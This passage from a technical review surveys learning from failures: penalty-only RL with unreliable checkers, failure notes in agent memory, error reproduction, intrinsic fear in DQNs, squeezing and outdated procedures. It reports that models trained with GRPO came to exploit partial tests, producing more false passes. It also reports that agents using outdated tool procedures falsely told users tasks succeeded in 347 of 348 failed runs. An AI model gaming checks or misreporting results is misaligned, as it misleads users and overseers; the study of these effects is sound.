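| NOPO, γ = 0.5 | 19.3 | 39.6 |
| NOPO, γ = 1 | 19.5 | 41.4 |
| NOPO, γ = 2 | 18.7 | 39.6 |

The untrained model averages 32.8 on the same three collections. NSR accounts for 5.8 of NOPO's 8.6-point improvement, so about two-thirds of the benefit comes from simply penalising failures. The fading penalty made no improvement on its own, and the remaining gain appeared only with the group weight. None of these versions combines the group weight with NSR's constant penalty, so it's unclear whether the fading penalty is necessary.

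With the 8B model, the group weight raised scores on all five benchmarks by 1.2 to 4.4 points. Even without the group weight, the fading penalty averaged 49.4, compared with 48.3 for GRPO.

Neither part fully prevents the instability that affects other penalty-only training. Xu and colleagues warn that entropy can diverge during long runs of methods dominated by penalties, meaning the model's choices become more and more random. They monitored entropy and evaluated the last version saved before any divergence. This requires no correct answers, so developers could do the same with a one-sided checker. But Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy to judge whether training is going well. For example, a model can become confidently wrong without becoming more random.

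### Correcting rewards for the checker's errors

Another approach keeps the passes but corrects their rewards using estimates of the checker's error rates. Cai and colleagues derived two such methods. Their *backward correction* replaces the reward *r* with

(*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If the checker passes a wrong answer with probability *a* = 0.1 and rejects a right one with probability *b* = 0.2, the reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. Wrong answers then get an average reward of 0 and right answers an average of 1, as they would with a perfect checker. But developers need to know both error rates, and when *a* + *b* is close to 1, the rewards vary wildly because they are divided by 1 − *a* − *b*.

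This correction has no effect if applied before GRPO calculates its scores, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly in the update.

Their *forward correction* needs only the false rejection rate, *b*. It weights each failure by *b* − 1 and each pass by *b*. With the same error rates, these weights are −0.8 and +0.2. Right answers pass 80% of the time, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers average −0.7. On average, the model learns only by avoiding wrong answers, because the small reward for passes offsets the penalties on right answers that the checker rejects.

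If the checker never rejects a right answer, *b* is zero and the weights become −1 and 0, which is NSR. This gives developers a theoretical reason to use penalties alone with a one-sided checker, since they don't need to know how often it accepts wrong answers. The formula also helps explain Weighted REINFORCE, whose weights of −1 and +0.1 are in the right proportion for a checker that rejects about 9% of right answers.

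Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with a rule-based mathematics checker, estimating *b* with a second checker. Across four models, the average single-attempt score on six benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with uncorrected rewards. Accepting the second checker's reversals without correcting the weights lowered the score for three of the four models. Cai and colleagues studied false rejections, whereas Xu and colleagues studied checkers with many false passes, so the two sets of results don't show which method is better.

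El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimated before training how often the checker accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. They set aside 20% of the data (about 1,500 problems for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems), changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the checker's errors. Correcting for these error rates raised one small model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. In programming, where the checker accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were only 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

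This method needs known answers for a fifth of the data, and those answers may not exist if only a one-sided checker is available. The deliberately altered answers may also be easier or harder to catch than the model's own mistakes. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all questions and left rates that vary by question to future work.

Xu and colleagues also object that a model learns to satisfy partial checks during training, so an estimate of *a* made before training becomes too low. Their results on CodeContests support this. After GRPO, a larger share of passes was wrong, and the public tests caught fewer of the wrong programs. After NOPO, the share of passes that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6%. Zhang, however, found that false passes stayed flat or declined when models trained with MBPP's original tests.

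The objection applies to corrections that use *a*, but not to the forward correction. With a one-sided checker, the forward correction's average penalty weakens as *a* rises but does not become a reward. The comparison with NSR is therefore also the closest test of NOPO against a correction method, and NOPO led NSR by 2.8 points on unseen problems.

Errors in the answer key are harder to correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied keys with wrong answers written by a language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed on this data even when given the true error rates, because the errors depended on the question. NOPO isn't designed for this case either, since a wrong key makes the checker reject right answers. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the answer keys.

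## Failure notes in the memory of language-model agents

Penalty-only training requires access to a model's weights, which developers who rent a model from another company usually don't have. Their agents can still learn from failures by reading notes about them in context.

### From a failed attempt to a note

Most systems of this kind follow the same four steps:

1. The software logs every action the agent takes and what the agent observes afterwards.
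2. A checker labels the attempt as passed or failed.
3. A language model reads the log and the label and writes one or more lessons.
4. The software adds some or all of the lessons to the agent's context for later tasks.

Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced an early version of this approach, Reflexion, in 2023. It turns feedback from a failed attempt into written guidance for the next try. Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline in tests with three language models on three sets of simulated tasks: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). On average, the models solved 52.9% of the test tasks with Reflexion and about 41% without memory. Results were better with Reflexion in all nine combinations of model and task set, though by only 0.3 points in one of them.

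*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed largely at Google, that learns from both successes and failures. It stores lessons as notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson. The notes record strategies from successful attempts and pitfalls from failed ones. For each new task, the system retrieves the notes from the most similar past tasks.

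The researchers used a set of online shopping tasks to test the effect of including failures in memory. The table shows success rates in percent for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 39.0% of the tasks without memory. Synapse and AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) are older systems designed to store only successful attempts.

| System | What it stores | Successes only | Successes and failures |
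|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Written lessons | 46.5 | 49.7 |
| Synapse | Whole attempts | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| AWM | Workflows | 44.4 | 42.2 |

Most of ReasoningBank's improvement came from storing successful attempts. Storing failed attempts as well added 3.2 points, or about six tasks, but it made Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) perform worse, probably because AWM presents every stored attempt as a procedure to follow.

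ReasoningBank has no access to the right answers, so a language model judges each attempt. On the shopping tasks, the judge was right 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The agent's success rate was similar with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate and highest with a perfect one. However, random flips don't test a judge that accepts the same kind of mistake every time.

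### Failure notes compared with success notes

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared the two kinds of note directly. GPT-5.5 answered everyday requests that typically needed three to more than ten calls to different tools, such as an email checker or a dictionary. The researchers had hidden these tools among many others, so GPT-5.5 first had to find them with a search function.

The researchers created four sequences of 200 tasks, each for an imaginary user such as a student or a shopper. After every 20 tasks, GPT-5.5 reviewed the logs and drafted up to two success lessons and two failure lessons per task. One attempt could yield both kinds, because failed attempts may include useful steps and successful ones may include mistakes. GPT-5.5 then merged the drafts into two lists of at most ten notes each. During the next 20 tasks, the agent read one list, both or neither, depending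 on the condition. The first 20 tasks had no notes, which left 180 per sequence and 720 per condition.

| Measure | No notes | Failure notes | Success notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed tools that the agent found | 75.2% | 81.0% | 78.7% | 81.1% |
| Needed tools that it called | 68.0% | 73.9% | 72.2% | 74.5% |
| Required calls that it made correctly | 66.0% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 72.4% |
| Share of its calls that were correct | 50.5% | 49.0% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
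| Turns per task | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Right final answers | 68.1% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

Failure notes helped the agent both find and call significantly more of the tools it needed than success notes did. With success notes, the agent's calls were significantly more accurate and it took significantly fewer turns. All three conditions with notes produced significantly more right answers than the condition without them, but they did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that either kind of note is better for getting the right answer.

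In one task, the agent needed ten pieces of evidence. Without notes, it made one general search and chose 20% of the tools it needed. With either kind of note, it chose 80% of them and made 16 calls. Those calls took ten turns with failure notes and five with success notes. The researchers compare failure notes to a checklist that keeps the agent looking for whatever is still missing.

This thoroughness raised costs. Including the cost of writing the notes, an agent with failure notes cost about 2.2 times as much per task on average as an agent without notes, and an agent with success notes cost about 1.9 times as much.

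The model that wrote the notes was not given the reference solutions or the grades for final answers, but it was told whether each tool call had worked, and a call worked only if it matched the reference solution. So the notes were based on feedback that was mostly accurate for both successes and failures. The main exception was that the benchmark accepts only one solution per task, so it rejected some calls that might have been reasonable. The experiment doesn't test the case where avoidance is most useful, when a reported failure is reliable but a reported success may not be.

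The failure notes recommended actions as well as forbidding them, because the researchers had asked for "constructive conditional guidance". For example, a note based on a failure could recommend a better search. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect of learning from failures separately from the effect of the advice in the notes.

### A known failure with a guessed cause

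Suppose an agent takes 30 actions in a simulated kitchen and fails its task. The failure is certain, but the model that writes the note has to guess the cause, because the log doesn't show which action was responsible or whether the agent left out a necessary one.

An agent can reuse a successful sequence of actions without knowing which steps mattered, at least while the situation stays the same. A note that only forbids a failed sequence of 30 actions achieves little, because the agent is unlikely to repeat all 30 exactly. A useful failure note has to identify a more specific cause, which may be the wrong one.

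Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied how often stored lessons lead to new failures. They collected 355 failed attempts by agents with memory at tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without it. A language model then compared each failure with a successful attempt and classified the cause:

| Cause of the new failure | Cases |
|---|---|
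| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was sound but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The lesson applied, but the agent misused it | 45 |
| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

In 52% of cases, the agent had followed something in its memory. These classifications rely on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal the real cause of a mistake.

Some of the wrong lessons came from successes. ExpeL, one of the systems in the study, learned only from successes in this test and still accounted for 31 of the 70 wrong lessons. One of its rules was that a task involving a lamp is complete once the object is next to the lit lamp. The agent also has to pick up the object, as it did in one of the successful attempts the rule was based on. AWM, which stores successful procedures, accounted for only 2.

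Lee and colleagues then compared lessons from successful and failed attempts on ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. Agents scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and highest with both. They could already solve most of these tasks without memory, so failures were probably rarer and therefore more informative. The success and failure labels were also accurate, because the researchers supplied the true result of every attempt.

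However, lessons from failures alone also caused the most new failures. On tasks they could normally solve without memory, agents given these lessons failed 9.3% of attempts in PlanCraft and 9.4% in ScienceWorld. When the agents could also read the original logs, these rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%.

WikiTrace, the system that provides the logs, links each lesson to a summary and the full log of the attempt behind it. The researchers instructed the agent to consult these sources if a lesson lacked a necessary detail, contradicted another lesson or came from a failed attempt. In one PlanCraft task, a lesson from a failure ruled out a valid procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the log of the successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no logs followed the wrong lesson and failed.

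Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources. Access to the sources made each task about 17% more expensive.

### How a wrong rule can return

A wrong lesson can also affect later lessons. If an agent follows ExpeL's lamp rule, it will leave objects beside the lamp, and the log will record this behaviour. A model that later reads the log may write a similar rule. Deleting the original rule would then leave both the log and the new rule in memory. Wang and colleagues call this process *error reproduction*.

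They propose an alternative called Anti-Persistence, which stores the logs and their results but not the lessons. For each new task, the agent uses similar past attempts in one of four ways:

| Mode | Records | Guidance for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attempts of either kind | The records themselves |
| Imitation | Successes | Patterns of action to reuse |
| Strategic | Successes | A plan with intermediate goals |
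| Corrective | Up to five failures, plus one success for contrast if available | Rules about what to avoid, with reasons |

In an invented example of the corrective mode, the agent has to heat an egg. Three similar attempts have failed, one because the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up first. The model uses these attempts to write rules, such as not heating an object unless the agent is holding it. After the task, the system discards the rules and keeps the log. A selection program chooses the mode for each task based on how well each mode has worked on similar tasks, and occasionally tries the alternatives.

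Wang and colleagues measured the effect of discarding this guidance instead of storing it for later tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and tasks | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7 | 54.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0 | 46.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7 | 96.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3 | 54.0 | 6.7 |

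On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout scored 29.3% with no memory and slightly lower with stored guidance. Fresh guidance may be more relevant because the model writes it for the task at hand, so the gains from using it are not direct evidence of error reproduction.

For more direct evidence, the researchers traced each new rule's predecessors, the rules that had been in the agent's context during the attempts that led to it. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often when it had retrieved that rule than when it had not. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more likely to be flagged if at least one predecessor had been, by as much as 55 percentage points. This is only a correlation. An agent may, for example, retrieve certain rules mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both those rules and their successors look harmful.

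In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-Next deliberately wrong rules for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. Its success rate was 23% without rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. Compared with having no rules, it completed five more tasks with the useful rules and about one fewer with the wrong ones. The agent did not write any new rules, so the test measured only the immediate effect of the rules it was given.

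Avoidance rules were not the best choice when the agent had to use one mode for every task. In this comparison, with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the strategic mode performed best on ALFWorld and imitation performed best on WebShop. Letting the program choose a mode for each task worked better than any fixed mode on both. The corrective mode also gives no guidance when no similar failures are on record, which may have been common on ALFWorld, where this model solved about 70% of tasks even without memory. The simulated environments reported the results, so there was little reason to distrust the recorded successes.

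Wang and colleagues found that storing lessons was harmful, whereas Lee and colleagues found it useful. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues wrote all their lessons from attempts made without memory and never updated them, so errors could not pass from one generation of lessons to the next. Both systems keep the original logs, so an agent can later reconsider the cause of a failure.

### Wording a failure note

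A note can be accurate about the failure and still exclude good actions. Suppose the agent in the leap-year example writes this note after fix A fails:

> Don't use divisibility by 4 to identify leap years.

The correct rule also begins with divisibility by 4, so an agent that followed this note would reject the right fix along with the wrong one. A better version describes the situation, the action and the evidence, and keeps the suspected cause separate:

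| Part of the note | Text |
|---|---|
| Situation | A leap-year function that must handle dates before 1901 or after 2099 |
| Action that failed | Returning "true" for every year divisible by 4, with no exceptions |
| Evidence | The test for 1900 expected "false" and got "true". The tests for 2023 and 2024 passed. The full log is attempt 14. |
| Suspected cause, not confirmed | The code has no exception for century years |
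| Next step | Check any new rule against both 1900 and 2000 |

The first row keeps the agent from applying the note to applications where fix A works. The second rules out fix A but not other code that uses divisibility by 4. The evidence lets a later agent check the suspected cause. It also names the test, so if that test proves faulty, the developers can find and delete the notes that depended on it.

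The lessons in these systems share some elements. In Lee and colleagues' system, each lesson states when it applies and when it doesn't, and links to its source. The notes in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* include the situation, the supporting evidence and a confidence level, which can be high only if several separate attempts clearly support the lesson. The researchers also instructed the model not to write a failure lesson just because a reasonable action had led to an unhelpful result. Lee and colleagues' comparison shows the value of linking to the evidence, but neither study tested the other elements separately.

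The usefulness of even a carefully worded failure note depends on how reliable the checker is. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* includes a real note about an agent that kept listing a folder's contents after a tool had confirmed that it had moved or deleted a file. Under this note, the agent should accept a clear confirmation and check again only if the response is ambiguous or reports an error, or if there is specific evidence of a problem. This saves time if the tool's confirmations are reliable, but if the tool sometimes confirms an operation that didn't happen, the note makes the agent less likely to notice.

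## Drifting back into states that used to be rewarded

An agent has no failure to record when a tool confirms an operation that never happened, or when an action stops being rewarded. If nothing in a previously rewarded state counts as a failure, an agent that only avoids failures has no reason to leave it.

### An empty shelf and a charger

Suppose a warehouse robot stores a value for each of its choices and always takes the one with the highest value. When the robot drops a parcel, an alarm records a failure, which lowers the value of the choice it had made by 1. Deliveries no longer change the values, but an earlier training programme rewarded them and left shelf A, where most parcels used to be, with a value of 3. Two new shelves, B and C, and waiting at the charger each have a value of 0. The robot breaks ties in the order B, C, charger, A.

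Shelf A is now empty. The robot drives there, finds nothing and drives back. It hasn't dropped anything, so the value stays at 3 and the robot returns to shelf A forever.

Resetting shelf A to 0 doesn't solve the problem. The robot tries B and drops a parcel, then tries C and drops another, so both shelves fall to −1. The charger is still at 0, and the robot can't drop a parcel while it waits there, so it never leaves, even though its second attempt at C would have succeeded.

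The outcome changes if every turn without a delivery counts as a failure. The table starts again from the original values.

| Turn | Choice and result | A | B | C | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | A, empty each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B, drops the parcel | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | C, drops the parcel | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | Charger, no delivery | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
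| 7 | A, empty | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | B, drops the parcel | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 | C, delivers | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The robot now chooses C until it fails there. If C continues to fail once in five attempts, its value falls by an average of 0.2 each time the robot chooses it, while the value of each other choice falls by 1. In the long run, the robot chooses C five times as often as each of the other three, or 62.5% of the time.

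Ameloot's rule, which counts a missed deadline as a failure, works the same way. The robot should apply such a rule only when it has an order to fill, because otherwise waiting is the right choice.

### How a network forgets a danger

Unlike a robot that keeps its values in a table, one that uses a neural network can forget that it failed at shelf B, because training on new examples changes weights that older answers also depend on. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this problem in the *deep Q-network* (DQN), which estimates how much reward each action will lead to.

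A DQN usually trains on samples from a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a danger, it stops producing new examples of that danger, and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. The network's estimates for the dangerous states can then drift until the agent returns to them. A larger penalty doesn't help once the examples are gone. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because the accidents become a smaller share of the store as it grows. For example, 100 accidents make up 1% of 10,000 steps but only 0.01% of a million.

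The researchers built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate this. A player stands on a hill and moves left or right, earning more reward per step the higher they are. Going too far either way causes a fall, which ends the game. The correct policy is to climb to a certain height and then turn back. The DQN learned to avoid falling, but with further training it began to move right wherever it was. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failure rate levelled off above zero.

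Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second neural network that estimates the probability *F* that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*:

1. After each catastrophe, the program saves the states within the fear radius as "danger" examples and the earlier states of that attempt as "safe" ones.
2. The second network trains on equal numbers of both. Catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep every danger example.
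3. When the DQN learns the value of an action, the program subtracts λ × *F* for the state the action leads to.

In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the agent could earn at most 1 point per step. A 25% chance of disaster therefore subtracted 10 points, at least as much as the agent could earn in ten steps at the top of the hill.

All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 games of Adventure Seeker. Intrinsic fear also far outperformed the plain DQN on Cart-Pole. With a short fear radius, however, some runs failed often because the second network gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers then used a radius of 20.

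They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward in all three. They had fewer catastrophes in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as before. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain DQN earned nothing in the few thousand games allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. Part of the benefit therefore came from more frequent feedback, not from remembering dangers. The agents also still learned from the game's rewards.

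Showing the DQN its stored catastrophes more often didn't improve on the plain version. A store of failures may therefore also need to include the states that led up to them, as Miao's later system FEMA does.

Intrinsic fear requires a second network, a reliable way to recognise catastrophes, and suitable values for λ and the fear radius. It can also lower the reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that the loss in average reward is at most λ × ε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second network is accurate, and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in dangerous states. With ε = 2%, this limit is 0.01 for the λ of 0.5 used in the Atari games and 0.8 for the λ of 40 used in Adventure Seeker. A limit of 0.8 does not rule out losing most of the possible reward.

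Work on such penalties has continued with *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025). FEMA's results on simulated robots support the broader idea of keeping failures separate from the policy.

### Why a penalty can strengthen the dominant answer

A language model can drift back even while training on new failures. Suppose it gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and training penalises D. The NSR formula raises the scores of A, B and C by 0.012, 0.006 and 0.0016, so A, the most likely option, receives 61% of the increase.

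Only A's probability rises. B's score also rises, but by less than A's, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Many training methods, including DPO and GRPO, in effect divide the penalty by the option's own probability. Here that makes the changes 50 times as large, so the effect is easier to see.

| Option | Before | After the penalty | After a penalty 50 times as large | After excluding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
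| A | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.687 | 0.612 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.254 | 0.306 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0 |

An exclusion list would have raised A, B and C in proportion. The larger penalty lowers D by only 0.015 but raises A by 0.087. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, even though neither had failed.

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove that penalising an option in a simple classifier always lowers that option's probability and raises the probability of the most likely other option. They call this the *squeezing effect*. It is stronger when the model already strongly favours one option and when the penalised option is unlikely.

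They use it to explain why long DPO training can make both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely when the answers in each pair come from people or another model. The lost probability goes to whatever the model was already most likely to write, which may explain why some models start repeating phrases.

The effect of a penalty therefore depends on which option it falls on. Penalising A makes the model's answers more varied, as in the earlier NSR example. A model that trains on its own answers will write A most often, so if the checker rejects A, most penalties will fall on A. But if A is a false pass or an idle state, it never receives a penalty, and every penalty on B, C or D makes A more likely.

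### Later studies of squeezing

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether penalties push a model in a consistent direction throughout training. They collected answers from the fully trained model, then calculated whether the penalties at each earlier checkpoint made those answers more likely.

In one study, two small Llama models were trained only on penalties to forget part of a set of fictional biographies. At every checkpoint examined, the penalties pushed the models towards their final answers. Some agreement was unavoidable, because only the penalties could have produced those answers, but the push could have been less steady. In PPO and GRPO, which also use rewards, the penalties mostly worked against the rewards and had no stable direction. Steady drift is therefore a greater concern when a model learns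 from penalties alone, though the study doesn't establish that the model drifts towards the answers it previously favoured.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that squeezing can become irreversible when a model trains on its own answers. As a good alternative becomes less likely, the model writes it less often and so has fewer chances to learn that it is right. They criticise NSR for not solving this problem, because it doesn't direct the freed probability towards neglected alternatives.

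To measure what a model could lose, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the correct solutions to 1,000 math problems, one token at a time. The model's first choice for the next token matched the solution 83.8% of the time, and one of its top eight choices did 97.5% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been equally good ways to continue, so a model that kept only its first choices would not necessarily lose 16% of its right answers.

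When their method penalises a token in a wrong answer, it also raises the combined probability of the other tokens that the original model ranked in its top eight. They report that this improves Pass@1 by up to 6% over training that keeps the model close to its original probabilities, and recovers 1.5% to 3.3% in Pass@K. However, the boost to each token is proportional to its current probability, so it is weakest for the alternatives that have almost disappeared.

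*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alternates GRPO with a phase where the model imitates some of its own less likely answers, including wrong ones. This restores variety, although it is almost the opposite of avoidance. On one mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.3% of problems within 128 attempts, 10 percentage points more than with GRPO alone. The paper attributes GRPO's lack of steady progress at 128 attempts to squeezing, but GRPO also rewards right answers, which narrows a model's choices too.

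A less drastic remedy is to weaken the penalties that do the most harm. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), tests a version of GRPO that reduces penalties on the tokens most likely to make correct answers less probable. In five comparisons, this version raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, in a 3-billion-parameter model, came mainly from one small test, and the scores on two others fell. NOPO's fading penalty is a related idea.

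The evidence on squeezing is mixed. In a case study with Qwen3-8B-Base, Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers led the model to explore more ways of reasoning. But *Gradient Coupling* (2025) warns that during agent training, squeezing might make a penalty encourage the mistake it was meant to prevent.

### Procedures that have gone out of date

Memory can also cause language-model agents to drift, without any change in their weights. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose tools had changed without warning. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renamed the field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent used "attendees" again, although the tool's current definition listed "guests". The service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it saved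 a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting.

The researchers tested six models on simulated calendar, task-list and mail services. Each agent first completed a task successfully, then did a similar one on either the same service or a version with one detail changed. Other agents did only the second task. The table shows the agents' success rates on the second task, in percent.

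| Information about the current version | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Documentation gives a number's new meaning | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| Only the documentation gives the new fields or values | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| The tool's definition also lists the new fields or values | 100 | 100 | 49 |

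Experience helped a lot while it remained valid, especially when the documentation was incomplete. Once it was out of date, agents that had it did worse than agents with none. They had largely stopped checking the documentation, searching it before acting in at most 6% of runs. More practice made the problem worse. With complete documentation, success on a changed service fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

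The service's reply couldn't be used to detect these failures, because the service accepted outdated requests as well as correct ones. The agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation. They were reusing a recorded success, and the experiment doesn't compare that with avoiding known failures.

Telling the agents that the service had been updated raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read the documentation raised it to 99% when the instruction appeared beside the request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was in their general instructions. When the documentation didn't explain the change, the success rate was 25% even with the instruction beside the request.

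Checking the result after acting was more reliable. The researchers told agents to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch. Success rose from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. The agents usually made the outdated request first, but discovered the failure when they read back the result. They made 6.5 and 10.6 calls to the model per task, respectively, compared with 2.9 and 3.1 for agents with valid experience and no such instruction.

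A service can make checking easier by returning the saved record after every change. This raised success from 45% to 79%, with 4.6 calls per task. In most of the remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong record and did nothing about it.

The agents also copied checks from their history. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves, the agents succeeded on a changed service 88% of the time if that task included a step that read back the result, and 58% of the time if it didn't. A stored success is therefore safer if the record includes the check that confirmed it. But the services in this study were small and each change affected one detail, so the figures may differ for real tools.

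### What the remedies cost

The remedies address different causes of drift, so paying for one may not remove the need for another.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep failures in a separate store | Forgotten dangers | Extra memory, often a second model, and false failures that persist |
| Discount old successes | Actions that no longer pay | Less use of procedures that still work |
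| Check after acting | Failures that produce no error | About 2 to 3 times as many model calls in the tests above |
| Penalise repeated visits without progress | Idle and unproductive states | Penalties on good actions that take time |

Discounting alone would not make the warehouse robot leave shelf A. If the robot multiplies A's value of 3 by 0.9 after each turn, the value approaches 0 but always stays above the untried shelves, which start at 0. If untried shelves start at 1 instead, the robot leaves A after 11 turns.

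How quickly to discount a success depends on how often the world changes and how well the agent could manage without it. In Xu and colleagues' tests with incomplete documentation, agents succeeded 100% of the time with valid experience, 23% with out-of-date experience and 63% with none. Using an old procedure is therefore better than ignoring it if it has more than a 52% chance of still working. If a tool had a 5% chance of changing each month, an agent should stop relying on an unchecked procedure after about a year. The calculation is different for agents that read back their results, which succeeded 69% of the time even with out-of-date experience.

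Penalizing repeated visits without progress pushes the agent out of a state that used to be rewarded and requires no record of when a success occurred. Temporarily banning recent moves also makes the agent leave, but the agent can return when the ban ends. Bak and Chialvo penalize once-successful connections less, which makes returning easier and helps only if the old answer becomes right again.

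Slow progress is hard to distinguish from none. Suppose shelf C produces a delivery on only one turn in five, while A, B and the charger never do. If the robot penalises every turn without a delivery, it will choose C only 29% of the time. Judging each choice over five turns raises this to about 50%, because C will usually produce at least one delivery in that time. But the robot then needs 15 turns instead of 3 to reduce the empty shelf's value to zero.

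## Avoiding actions that were good

Bad luck can lead an agent to avoid an action that usually works. This mistake tends to last longer than overrating a bad action, because the agent stops using the good action and so learns nothing more about it.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

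An agent that overestimates an action keeps choosing it and corrects the estimate from further results, but an underestimate stays wrong because the agent stops choosing the action. Denrell and March attribute this bias to the tendency to repeat successful actions. Imitating successes can therefore cause the same mistake as avoiding failures, because both make an agent use an action less after a bad result.

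The bias especially affects risky and novel actions. According to *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, a risky action gives very poor results more often than a safe one with the same average, and one such result can make a person abandon the action. A novel action has few past results, so each bad one counts for more.

An agent can underestimate an action without dropping it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses a learner who tries an action twice, then tries it ten more times if the average payoff is positive and only once more otherwise. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, yet the learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative in 58.7% of cases.

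The reason is that later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. After a first average of +1, ten more tries bring the expected final average down to 1/6. After a first average of −1, a single further try brings it up only to −2/3. If the cutoff between a good and a bad start is the action's true mean, the bias is

bias = −σ × √*k* × (*h* − *l*) / (√(2π) × (*k* + *l*) × (*k* + *h*))

Here σ is the standard deviation, *k* is the number of first tries, and *h* and *l* are the numbers of further tries after a good and a bad start. A learner who gives up after a bad start has an *l* of 0 and a bias of −0.235, so one further try removes 40% of the bias. Trying the action more often after a bad start than after a good one would reverse the bias.

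Applying Bayes' rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Denrell proves that learners who apply it with an accurate starting belief have no bias on average. But most of them still end up underestimating an action if they try it more when it looks good, and if payoffs and starting beliefs follow normal distributions.

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. The cost is that the learner also takes longer to abandon actions that really are bad. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, give an example with a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average. The learner has a learning rate α, which sets how far each result moves its estimate, and a parameter β, which sets how strongly it favours the option with the higher estimate.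 In the long run, it prefers the worse, safe option whenever

α × (β + 1) > 2

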